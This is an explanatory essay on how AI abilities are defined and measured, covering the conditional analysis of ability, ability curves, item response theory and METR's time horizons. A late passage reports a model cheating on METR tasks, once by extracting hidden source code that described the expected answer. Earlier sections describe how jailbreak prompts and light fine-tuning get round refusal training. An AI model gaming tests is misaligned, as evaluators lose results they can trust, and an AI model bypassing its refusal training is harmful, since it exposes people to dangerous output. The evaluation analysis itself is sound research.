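CAMA adapts the conditional analysis, an old account of human ability under which a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea appears in the work of David Hume, who in 1748 described liberty as "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will". Other versions replace trying with choosing, deciding or intending.

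Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, show the appeal of counting only the cases in which someone tries. Their example is Susie, a small child who is hopeless at darts. She is very unlikely to hit the bullseye on her next throw, and also very unlikely to say "The world is everything that is the case", since small children don't talk like that. Yet she is able to say the sentence, because she would say it if she tried, and we can't say the same about the bullseye. We can't learn this difference from how often she does each thing. Similarly, a language model may be able to write a limerick about drainage even if it has never written one.

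For models, Harding and Sharadin's definition amounts to this:

M is able to do the task if and only if there is some B in which the following holds reliably across the queries: if T(q, B) = 1, then s(q, B) = 1

As in the threshold account, B is the background conditions and s(q, B) is the success score. T(q, B) is 1 if the best explanation of the model's output is that it was directed at the task. Without the clause about T, this would be the orthodox analysis.

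Harding and Sharadin use "trying" as shorthand for T = 1, whether or not the model is really trying. We often explain people's actions by their aims. If a man is patting his pockets beside a locked car, we suppose he is looking for his keys, and we expect him to stop when he finds them. Harding and Sharadin judge explanations of a model's output in the same way, by what they predict would happen if circumstances changed. An evaluator can therefore investigate whether a model was trying to add without deciding whether it has intentions.

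### Changing the numbers and changing the words

Their behavioural test for trying is whether the output changes when the evaluator changes the input in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same when she makes a change that doesn't matter. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it was adding, it should give a different answer when she replaces 23 with 24, and still answer 57 when she asks for "the sum of 23 and 34".

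A model can try to do a task and still get it wrong. For example, a model that answers 67 for every wording of the question, and 68 when 24 replaces 23, is trying to add but making a consistent mistake.

The test gives the right verdict on the two prompts that produced 57 by coincidence.

| What the model is doing | Output when 24 replaces 23 | Output when "plus" replaces "+" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
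| Adding | 58 | 57 | Attempt |
| Repeating the 57 in the prompt | 57 | 57 | Not an attempt |
| Picking at random from 50 to 60 | Probably not 57 | Probably not 57 | Probably not an attempt |

If all eleven numbers are equally likely, the random picker passes both parts about 8% of the time. With three changes of each kind, it passes about one time in 1,800.

The evaluator has to choose her changes to the query carefully, because a model that adds should answer 57 to both 23 + 34 and 24 + 33. Replacing only 23 with 24 should change its answer, but it would also change the answer of a model that copies the first number or multiplies the two. Harding and Sharadin require adding to explain the output better than its rivals do, so she needs changes for which the rival explanations predict different answers. If she replaces 34 with 35, the copier's answer stays the same, while the adder's should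 go up by 1. Replacing 23 with 24 can still distinguish adding from multiplying if she checks the size of the change, since the multiplier's answer goes up by 34 instead of 1.

If a prompt contains the answer, changing the query doesn't show whether the model is adding. Suppose the prompting strategy turns (23, 34) into "Repeat the number 57". If the evaluator changes the query to (24, 34), the strategy produces "Repeat the number 58", and the model outputs the correct sum without adding. She has to keep the query fixed and change the answer in the prompt instead. If "Repeat the number 61" produces 61, the model was only repeating. She can check a prompt that contains a table of sums by putting a wrong entry in the table, although a model that can add might still follow the table.

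### From a definition to a protocol

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a procedure for evaluators:

1. Choose an operationalisation of the ability and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each set.
3. Turn each query into an input, run it through the model and record the output.
4. Check whether each output is an attempt, using a test chosen in advance, and discard the outputs that are not.
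5. Credit the model with the ability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the queries it attempts.

A model tested on 200 sums might produce 120 outputs that count as attempts, 108 of them right. The other 80 outputs are refusals or remarks about something else, and none contains the right answer. The raw success rate is 108 out of 200, or 54%, while the rate among attempts is 108 out of 120, or 90%. With a threshold of 80%, the model fails if every output counts and passes if only attempts do.

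If the model skipped 80 sums for reasons unrelated to the sums themselves, 90% is a good estimate of how it would do if it tried them all. But if the 80 were the hard ones, 90% describes only easy sums. Let u be the unknown success rate it would have on the sums it didn't attempt:

success rate if it tried every sum = 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × u

The model's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 54%, if it got all 80 missing sums wrong, to 94%, if it got them all right. To reach 80%, it would need to get at least 65% of the missing sums right.

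The definition concerns what the model would do if it tried, but the protocol records what it did on the queries where it happened to try. In the notation of causal inference, these are different probabilities:

P(success | the model tries) and P(success | do(the model tries))

The first looks only at the cases in which the model tried. The second, with "do", is the success rate if someone intervened to make it try in every case. Xia Hu and colleagues use an intervention of this kind in their definition of capability for image and video tasks:

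capability on a step = P(success on the step | do(earlier steps set to a chosen state))

Evaluators can supply the right answers to the earlier steps for every item, so no item drops out of the count. If they kept only the items on which a model got the earlier steps right by itself, they might be left with the easy ones.

An evaluator can't directly make a model try, but she can look for a prompt that gets it to attempt nearly everything. If a new prompt produces 196 attempts at 200 sums and 176 right answers, the success rate if the model tried every sum must lie between 88% and 90%. This is much more informative than a 90% success rate on 120 attempts.

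When she can't find such a prompt, she can at least check which sums are missing. Suppose 110 of the 200 sums involve no carrying and 90 do.

| Kind of sum | In the test | Attempted | Right | Success among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carrying | 110 | 105 | 102 | 97% |
| Carrying | 90 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| All | 200 | 120 | 108 | 90% |

If the model did as well on the sums it didn't try as on those of the same kind that it did try, it would get about 71% of the whole test right, which is below the threshold. This estimate is rough because the figure for carrying comes from only 15 sums.

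Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence gets weaker as the evaluator discards more outputs, and that she should be wary if the model tries on only a narrow range of queries. In that case, they suggest, it might be better to look at the model's internal states. But their protocol sets no minimum number of attempts, and one set of conditions is enough. An evaluator could therefore conclude that a model can add after a single prompt led it to attempt three easy sums and get them right. She should decide before the test what share of the queries a model must attempt, and report the share it did attempt alongside the success rate.

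### How the test can discard mistakes

The behavioural test can bias the result even if the model tries every time. When a model is unsure of an answer, rewording the prompt may change its output, and the evaluator will then discard that output as a non-attempt.

A model that tries to add every time might have, whatever the wording, a 70% chance of being right and a 3% chance of giving each of ten wrong answers. Suppose the evaluator asks each question in two wordings and keeps the output only if both answers agree. Both are right 49% of the time, and both give the same wrong answer only 0.9% of the time. Among the outputs she keeps, the success rate is about 98%, because she has discarded nearly all the mistakes.

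The effect would be smaller but still noticeable for a real model. In the paraphrase study by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 averaged 73.7% on TruthfulQA. An evaluator who discarded the questions it got right in some wordings and wrong in others would report a success rate of about 80%. The rate would be even higher if she also discarded the questions on which its wrong answers differed from one another.

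One remedy is to use the model's outputs as a group to judge whether it is trying. If its answers mostly vary with the numbers as they would if it were adding, the evaluator can count every numerical answer it gives under those conditions, including the unstable ones. She would still exclude refusals and off-topic remarks. This is compatible with CAMA, since Harding and Sharadin offer their behavioural test as only one way to tell whether a model is trying.

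### What refusal training changes

Separating attempts from successes helps to explain how prompts and training affect a model. If a model never succeeds without trying, then:

success rate = share of queries attempted × success rate among attempts

Harding and Sharadin suggest that different kinds of prompt affect different parts of this product. Worked examples can get a model to attempt the intended task instead of another. Asking it to write out its reasoning mainly makes it more likely to succeed when it does try.

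They explain refusal training in the same way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the second one rates highly. Harding and Sharadin think this usually leaves an ability such as writing hate speech intact but makes the model much less likely to try. The invented figures in this table show the difference.

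| Situation | Attempts | Success among attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before refusal training | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| After training, ordinary prompt | 2% | 80% | 1.6% |
| After training, jailbreak prompt | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| After training that damaged the ability, jailbreak prompt | 90% | 20% | 18% |

In support of their view, they note that refusal training is brief compared with the training before it, and that common methods penalise large departures from the original model's outputs. Jailbreak prompts can also get around refusal training, and a little further fine-tuning can easily undo it, as Qi and colleagues found in 2023. The evidence from jailbreaks and fine-tuning is more convincing, because even brief training could in principle damage an ability. But all of this evidence dates from 2023 or earlier, and later methods may not all work in the same way. Training designed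 to remove dangerous knowledge could lower the success rate among attempts as well as how often the model tries.

A developer can check by giving the model the same jailbreak before and after the training and comparing how often its attempts succeed. Using the same jailbreak both times matters because a strange prompt may itself make the answers worse.

People who measure jailbreaks often record only whether the model tried. Harding and Sharadin quote a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues that counted a jailbreak as successful if the model made "a reasonable attempt" at the request. This is a sensible way to test refusal training, but it doesn't show that the model's instructions for building a bomb, for example, would work.

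Harding and Sharadin recommend also reporting a model's propensity to try, since people often care how frequently it will do something in practice. A company that runs a chatbot for teenagers needs the overall success rate with ordinary prompts, including cases where the model doesn't try. Someone worried that thieves might copy the model should look at its success rate among attempts, because thieves can undo the refusal training.

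An output filter doesn't change whether the model tries or what it is able to do. Harding and Sharadin say that the filter "masks" the ability, a term from the philosophy of dispositions that also fits their example of a vase in bubble wrap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different case, in which a crystal glass would turn into steel just before anyone struck it. A product that passed every dangerous request to a weaker model would be rather like this glass, because a tester who sent it dangerous requests would learn nothing about the stronger model.

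### Giving each model its own best prompt

Harding and Sharadin argue that it is unfair to compare two models by giving them the same prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may hinder another. Suppose model A scores 85% and model B scores 65% with one prompt, while A scores 60% and B scores 88% with a second. An evaluator who used only the first prompt would conclude that A was far better, and one who used only the second would conclude the opposite. Harding and Sharadin would compare each model's best score, which means comparing A's 85% with B's 88%.

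Harding and Sharadin contrast this with HELM, a 2022 evaluation framework by Liang and colleagues that uses the same prompting strategy for every model. Liang and colleagues regard prompts as part of how users behave, and knew that other prompts might give better results. Harding and Sharadin reply that we should distinguish what a model can do from what its users can do with it. Both comparisons are useful. A shop choosing a chatbot for customers who will never learn special prompts should test models with the wordings those customers would use, while a company with staff to write prompts should test each model with its best prompt.

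Choosing the best prompt for each model could reward prompts that give away the answers. CAMA rules these out because a model that only repeats what it finds in the prompt isn't trying to do the task. But comparing success among attempts can also be unfair:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 120 easier sums | 108 (90%) | 114 (95%) |
| Right on the 80 harder sums | None attempted | 46 (58%) |
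| Success among attempts | 90% | 80% |
| Success on all 200 sums | 54% | 80% |

Model A has the higher success rate among attempts, but B did better on the sums that A attempted. An evaluator who discards non-attempts should therefore compare models on the queries that both attempted, and report how many queries each model did not attempt.

### The golfer, the sweets and the aeroplane

Philosophers have long known of counterexamples to the conditional analysis. Austin's golfer seems to have been able to hole a short putt, but she tried and missed, so it isn't true that she would have holed it if she tried. One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that the conditional analysis concerns only specific ability. On this view, she lacked the specific ability to hole that putt but still had the general ability to hole putts like it. Mandelkern and colleagues object that we can naturally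 say that a golfer facing a shot is able to make it, though he might miss if he tries.

Claims about ability are harder to interpret in the past tense. Boylan and Schultheis, in *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis*, give the example "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night". On one prominent reading, this implies that Luc did lift the suitcase, and they argue that it also presupposes that he tried. So a report that a model "was able to" fix a bug may mean only that it tried and succeeded once.

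CAMA deals with the golfer by requiring only that attempts succeed reliably. It has more trouble with people who can't try. In a 1968 example by Keith Lehrer, a man is offered a bowl of red sweets but has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he tried to take one, he would succeed, but his aversion makes him unable to touch them. Mandelkern and colleagues mention a similar case, related to one by Roderick Chisholm, in which Len is in a coma. If Len tried to take a walk, he would have to be conscious, and so he would walk. But we wouldn't say he is able to take a walk now.

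Harding and Sharadin consider a model trained to refuse so perfectly that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. They think we would want to say that it had lost the ability. Yet it might still be true that the model would write hate speech if it tried, although they doubt that such a claim about a model is definitely true or false. The protocol wouldn't help settle the matter, since there would be no attempts to examine.

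They could adopt an amendment by Mandelkern and colleagues. On the amended analysis, someone is able to do a thing if and only if some action is "practically available" to her and she would do the thing if she tried to do that action. The man with the aversion is not able to take a sweet, because taking one is not practically available to him. The amendment also covers things that people do only when they aren't trying to. For example, David can breathe normally for five minutes, but not if he concentrates on doing so. If he tries to work on a paper instead, he will breathe normally.

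Models also do things they aren't trying to do. A medical chatbot might recommend a dangerous dose while trying to recommend a safe one. Under CAMA, an evaluator testing for the ability to give dangerous advice would discard that output, but the hospital using the chatbot needs to know about it.

What is practically available to a person can depend on what they know. Mandelkern and colleagues imagine Lizzie on a falling plane with a hundred buttons in front of her, one of which turns on the autopilot while the others ignite the fuel. She is able to press any of them, but if the crew asked whether anyone could turn on the autopilot, it would be wrong of her to answer "I can!" Someone who knew that the seventh button was the right one could truthfully say that Lizzie can turn on the autopilot, and that she only has to press that button. Mandelkern and colleagues accept both ways of speaking.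 A user who doesn't know the one prompt that makes a model write good malware is in Lizzie's position. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires only that suitable conditions exist, so it is closer to the second way of speaking.

They suggest measuring how available an action is to a language model by the total probability of the outputs that would count as doing it. A model with perfect refusal training has zero probability of attempting hate speech, so the amended analysis gives the result they want. But real training only makes attempts less likely, so the evaluator must decide how probable an action must be to count as available, and which prompt to use. If she used only ordinary prompts, refusal training might seem to remove abilities that a jailbreak could still bring out.

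According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the amendment is incomplete because Mandelkern and colleagues don't explain why taking a sweet is available to most people but not to the man with the aversion. Kearl and Wallace (2024) argue in *Agentive modals and agentive modality* that the best recent conditional accounts take the ability to perform basic actions for granted. They accept this in a theory of what sentences with "can" mean, but not in an explanation of what ability is, and they expect that no conditional approach will provide such an explanation.

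This objection is less damaging to CAMA as a guide to testing. Harding and Sharadin don't claim the conditional analysis is a complete theory of ability, and an evaluator can measure the probability of an output without first deciding what the model is able to do. She still has to judge which outputs count as attempts at hate speech, but she would have to make a similar judgement under any account of ability.

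### Where changing the input doesn't help

Harding and Sharadin concede that their behavioural test doesn't suit every task. For some, such as translation, they think any change to the input may matter, which would leave no irrelevant changes for the second part of the test to use. That seems too pessimistic, since an evaluator could replace "Translate this into French" with "Put this into French" and leave the sentence itself alone. A greater difficulty is that a sentence can have several good translations, so a model might change its output while still trying to translate. The evaluator would have to check whether the new output was still a translation of the sentence, instead of requiring identical words.

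An evaluator may also not know whether a change is large enough. For example, if they reword a question only lightly to test whether a model has memorised the answer, the model may still recognise the question.

The test also cannot separate two abilities that would produce the same behaviour under all conditions. Harding and Sharadin give the example of understanding language and being sensitive to which words tend to occur together. If the two would never lead to different outputs, no change to the input can show which one a model has. Even if they would differ on some inputs, a finite number of tests may miss the difference. They therefore expect that evaluators will sometimes have to look inside the model, and perhaps alter its internal representations, to find out what it was trying to do.

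### How reliable is "reliably"?

CAMA changes which outputs an evaluator counts, but she still has to decide whether being right on 90% of attempts is "reliable". The difficulties of choosing a threshold therefore apply to CAMA too.

"Reliably" can also mean either that a model succeeds across different tasks or that it succeeds each time it tries the same task. The steady model and the erratic one differed in the second sense. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an invented example in which a model tries each task four times. After a change in the test, the model still solves 90% of the tasks at least once, but the share it solves on all four attempts falls from 90% to zero.

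*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) calls the share of tasks a model solves at least once in three runs (pass@3) its "capability ceiling" and the share it solves in all three (pass^3) its "reliability floor". It also reports how many of the tasks solved at least once were failed in another run. This standard for "capable" is looser than Harding and Sharadin's, since one success in three runs is enough. If every run was a genuine attempt, discarding non-attempts would change none of the figures, and the evaluator would still have to decide whether a model that solves a task once in three tries is able to do it.

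## Should ability be reported as a curve instead of a pass mark?

Even when evaluators count only attempts, they get a single success rate averaged over easy and hard queries. Voudouris and colleagues object to this averaging because they see an ability as a relationship between how demanding a task is and how likely the system is to succeed at it. They argue that evaluators should measure the whole relationship and report it as a curve.

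To show what is wrong with an average, they imagine people who want to know how hot a cup of tea is but have no theory of how heat makes liquids expand. These people dip eight things into the tea, including tubes of unknown liquids with a single mark on each, a piece of chocolate, and two people's hands. Then they count how many react, meaning that a liquid passes its mark, the chocolate melts or a person flinches. Five of the eight do, so they announce that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%.

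Hotter tea would usually cause more reactions, so the number has some value. But a different set of tubes would give a different number for the same tea, and nobody could use the number to predict what boiling water would do. Voudouris and colleagues think a score of 62.5% on MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems, has the same faults when used to measure mathematical ability.

### Demands and incentives

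Voudouris and colleagues treat abilities as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. An engineer who wants to measure fragility doesn't hit glasses with whatever is lying around and report the share that broke. She hits the same kind of glass harder and harder and records how the chance of breaking changes with the force. For a machine learning model, the quantity to estimate is:

p(v | π, θ)

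Here v is the behaviour of interest, such as a right answer, π is the features of the situation that affect it, and θ is the properties of the system. The evaluator keeps θ fixed and varies π to see how the probability of v changes. She needs evidence that the features in π cause success or failure, but she doesn't have to explain how they do so inside the network. Similarly, an engineer can find the force that breaks a glass without knowing why glass is brittle.

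Some features in π make a task harder, such as the number of steps in a calculation. Voudouris and colleagues call these demands, and they define an ability as a disposition that varies with them. Other features make the system more or less inclined to do something without making it harder. They call these incentives, and a disposition that varies with them is a propensity. For example, an evaluator could study how readily a model gives advice that it should withhold by varying how well the user justifies the request, how urgent the need seems, and whether the prompt suggests that someone is monitoring the conversation. (Oddly, Voudouris and colleagues present this as a measure of honesty, though a model could give such advice without any dishonesty.)

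Ability and propensity curves may have different shapes. A model's success rate usually falls as a task's demands rise, but its propensity to do something might rise and then fall as an incentive grows. Ability and propensity are also harder to separate in a test than in theory, because one change can affect both. A longer task gives a model more steps to get wrong, and it may also make the model more likely to look for a way around them.

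### A curve for arithmetic

Voudouris and colleagues illustrate their method with arithmetic. The evaluator first specifies which system she is testing, then proposes features that might make a calculation harder, such as the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. She measures these features before she tests the model, so that her definition of difficulty doesn't depend on which calculations the model gets wrong. She then varies the features systematically and estimates the success rate at each level. Voudouris and colleagues give no results, so the figures in this table are invented.

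| Steps in the calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 76% |
| 2 | 98% | 74% |
| 4 | 90% | 70% |
| 8 | 50% | 67% |
| 16 | 12% | 63% |
| Average | 70% | 70% |

With any pass mark for the average, the models would either both pass or both fail. But A is the better choice for two-step calculations, and B is much better for sixteen-step ones, as long as the user can check its answers. A seems to lose track of long calculations, while B gets about a quarter of even the simplest ones wrong, perhaps because it has trouble with the answer format.

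Unlike an average, a curve also stays the same when the mix of questions changes. An evaluator who wants a single figure could report the longest calculation a model gets right at least 90% of the time, which is four steps for A. B doesn't reach 90% at any length.

Curves require much more testing than averages, however. Five levels of each of the three features would make 125 combinations, and testing each with 50 problems would take 6,250 problems. Arithmetic is also an easy case, because anyone can count steps and digits. Voudouris and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows which features make a mathematical proof or a cyberattack hard for a language model. They regard finding out as the main scientific task, and are encouraged by the history of thermometers, which people improved for a long time despite mistaken theories of heat.

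### When difficulty comes from the scores

Educational testers have long had a way to draw such curves without a theory of what makes questions hard. Item response theory (IRT) estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that system j succeeds on question i is:

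p = exp(θⱼ − bᵢ) / (1 + exp(θⱼ − bᵢ))

Here θⱼ is the system's ability and bᵢ is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the system has a 50% chance of success.

| Difficulty of the question | System with ability 1 | System with ability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 88% |
| 1 | 50% | 73% |
| 3 | 12% | 27% |

The weaker system scores 73% on questions of difficulty 0, and the stronger one scores the same on questions of difficulty 1. IRT can therefore distinguish two systems that got the same score on different tests. An examiner can also use the estimates to shorten a test by choosing the most informative question each time.

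Voudouris and colleagues object that estimating difficulty and ability this way is circular if evaluators have only the scores. A question is rated difficult because many systems failed it, and a system is rated able because it succeeded where others failed. Evaluators don't learn what makes a question hard, so they can't write a new one of difficulty 3. Two questions might both have that difficulty, one because it contains long numbers and the other because it is obscurely worded.

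They also object that the estimates depend on which other systems take the test. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so evaluators have to choose a zero for the scale, for example by setting the average ability to 0. Suppose three models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and a fourth with an ability of 4 is added. The average is now 1, so resetting it to 0 moves the original three to −2, −1 and 0, although none of them has changed.

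That shift alone is harmless, like changing from Celsius to kelvin, because the differences between the models stay the same. The objection is more serious when different questions are hard for different models. If several new models can run code, questions with long numbers will be rated as easier. An older model that took a test full of long numbers will then get less credit, even compared with another older model that took a different test.

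The circularity isn't a necessary part of IRT. Psychologists who study working memory use similar models with a theory that predicts which lists people will find hard to remember. Voudouris and colleagues also mention the linear logistic test model, in which difficulty depends on features of the question. For arithmetic, it might be:

b = w₁ × (number of steps) + w₂ × (number of digits)

Once an evaluator has estimated the weights w₁ and w₂, she can calculate the difficulty of a question that no system has tried. She still has to check that steps and digits are the right features.

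### Equal accuracy, unequal ability

Jo and Wilson take a more permissive view. They argue that every test score assumes some theory of what ability is, and they describe five such theories. They also argue that no theory is best for every purpose and that evaluators should choose one openly.

| Theory | What it estimates | What the evaluator has to supply or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Classical test theory | The average score | Nothing beyond the answers |
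| Item response theory | A position on a hidden scale | The difficulty of each question |
| Cognitive diagnostic models | Which skills the test-taker has mastered | The skills that each question requires |
| Bayesian network skill models | Mastery of skills that depend on one another | How the skills are connected |
| Response time models | Speed, usually alongside accuracy | How long each question normally takes |

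A person's hesitation may indicate effort, but a chatbot's delay often comes from its hardware or a busy server. Jo and Wilson suggest that for models that can decide how long to reason, the amount of computation they use may be more informative than their response time.

They applied the first four theories to seven small open models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The models did eight tasks, with 20 wordings of each question. One Qwen model was equally accurate at deciding whether words belonged to a category and at telling which of two statements was sarcastic. Its ability estimate from IRT was lower for sarcasm because the category questions were harder.

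This result has the same circularity, because Jo and Wilson's method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so "harder" roughly means that these models failed more often. Their formula also has no term for guessing, although a model guessing between two options will be right half the time however hard the question is.

The choice of theory also affected the conclusions about particular skills. The tested models did badly at recommending films, and weak social reasoning was the only possible explanation in the cognitive diagnostic model. The Bayesian network also included world knowledge as a possible explanation, and it gave markedly higher estimates of social reasoning from the same answers.

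Jo and Wilson generally got the same ranking of the seven models from average scores as from IRT, so the average would usually have been enough to pick the best one. They accept that developers may want a simple score to compare versions quickly. The theory matters more when someone claims that a model has a particular skill. For such claims, Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators record what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, what they varied or held fixed, and whether another theory would lead to the same conclusion.

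### METR's time horizons

The best-known curve in AI evaluation comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR orders tasks by how long they take a skilled person, so the measure of difficulty doesn't come from the models' scores. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so the time horizon is not how long a model can work by itself, though it is often mistaken for that.

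METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to do them and averages the times of those who succeed, or relies on estimates when it has no reliable times. It then has the model try each task several times and fits a curve to the results. The formula that METR (2026) gives in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* is equivalent to:

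P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same shape as the Rasch model's, with log t as the difficulty, but METR can work out t before the model takes the test.

On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, for 50% success. For 80% success it was only 27 minutes, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* also reported. These two points are enough to find the slope. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so:

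(289 / 27)^β = 4, which gives β = ln 4 / ln(289 / 27) ≈ 0.58

With this slope, the odds of success fall by a third each time a task doubles in length. The task length for any success rate p is then:

t = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β)

| Success rate | Length of task | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | METR |
| 80% | 27 minutes | METR |
| 90% | About 7 minutes | Calculated from the same curve |
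| 98% | About 22 seconds | Extrapolation |
| 99% | About 7 seconds | Extrapolation |

The last two rows follow from the shape of the curve and are not findings about Opus 4.5. In a post on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks in each range of lengths. The tasks would also need to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero. Yet METR also says that some work needs a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating, so such work depends on the least reliable part of the curve.

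A curve can also show that neither of two models is better at every task length. METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, much shorter than Opus 4.5's, but its 80% horizon of 32 minutes was longer than Opus 4.5's. The two fitted curves cross at about 46 minutes, where both models would succeed about three-quarters of the time. On these figures, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the better choice for shorter tasks and Opus 4.5 for longer ones, but both estimates are uncertain enough that the real order could be different.

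### How stable the curve is

In January 2026, METR increased its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The new estimates in METR (2026), *Time Horizon 1.1*, differ from the old ones, though the models had not changed.

| Model | 50% horizon on the original tasks | 50% horizon on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
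| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The new figure for Opus 4.5 has a 95% confidence interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. The differences between generations of models are much larger than the effect of the new tasks. Opus 4.5's horizon is about 90 times that of GPT-4. It would be hard to compare models this far apart by their average scores, because most tests would be too hard for one or too easy for the other.

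In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 then had the longest horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The shape of the fitted curve can affect the estimated horizons in surprising ways. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This could only improve its record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. The few real failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which raised its predicted success rate on long tasks. Using other reasonable curves changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by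 a factor of 2.

In an earlier case, the curve was far from the data. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task that took two to four hours. Its success rate seems to have dropped suddenly, and METR's formula can't fit a sudden drop without also becoming very steep everywhere else.

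Like any success rate, the curve also depends on background conditions. When METR changed the software that runs its tests, OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78 on the original tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. The confidence intervals are wide enough that chance could explain much of these changes, but when METR compared the results task by task, o3 did significantly better with the old software.

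### Tasks of equal length can be unequally hard

A model with a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks might always complete the same half of them, or it might complete each one about half the time. METR reports that GPT-5 was somewhere in between. On tasks that take people from 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a task that the model always fails would not help, and a user couldn't tell from a task's length whether it was one of those.

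*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed METR's results with a form of IRT that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. An 80% horizon can then mean the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length, or on a randomly chosen task of that length. For one recent model, probably Opus 4.5, the first figure was about 110 minutes and the second about 5 minutes, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate.

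METR's own figure was 42 minutes. People who work on its estimates replied that their method is closer to the second meaning, because they fit the curve to all the tasks at each length. The author then withdrew the claim that METR had used the first. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the very low figure came from treating rough guesses of human times as measurements. The disagreement is therefore partly about how unequal the tasks are and partly about how accurately anyone knows their lengths.

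Those lengths are uncertain. METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates the rest. It reports that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of people.

Human time is independent of the models' scores, so METR avoids the circularity of IRT. But on Voudouris and colleagues' account, even perfect timings would leave a problem, because the time a task takes people isn't what makes a model fail at it. One task may take a person two hours because it has forty simple steps, and another because it depends on one obscure idea. A model may do the first easily and be unable to do the second. METR has found that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, partly because models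 perceive the screen poorly. An evaluator could explain this gap by also measuring how much each task depends on vision, but not from human time alone.

### How to score a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

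METR then had to decide how to score these results, and the choice made a very large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose a model tries a task eight times, solves it properly twice, fails twice and cheats four times. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR discards the cheating attempts, and 75% if cheating counts as success.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
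|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as success is hard to defend, because reading the answer isn't doing the task. But counting it as failure can underestimate a model's ability, since the model may cheat at tasks it could have solved. Discarding the runs in which a model cheated resembles Harding and Sharadin's rule of counting only attempts, and has the same weakness. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

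METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. (OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication. METR says that its conclusions did not change as a result.)

In Voudouris and colleagues' terms, a propensity to cheat had spoiled the measurement of an ability. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can influence how often models cheat. An evaluator could therefore measure the propensity separately by varying how clearly the instructions forbid shortcuts and how easy the shortcuts are to find. To measure the ability, she would still have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

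### Beyond the tested range

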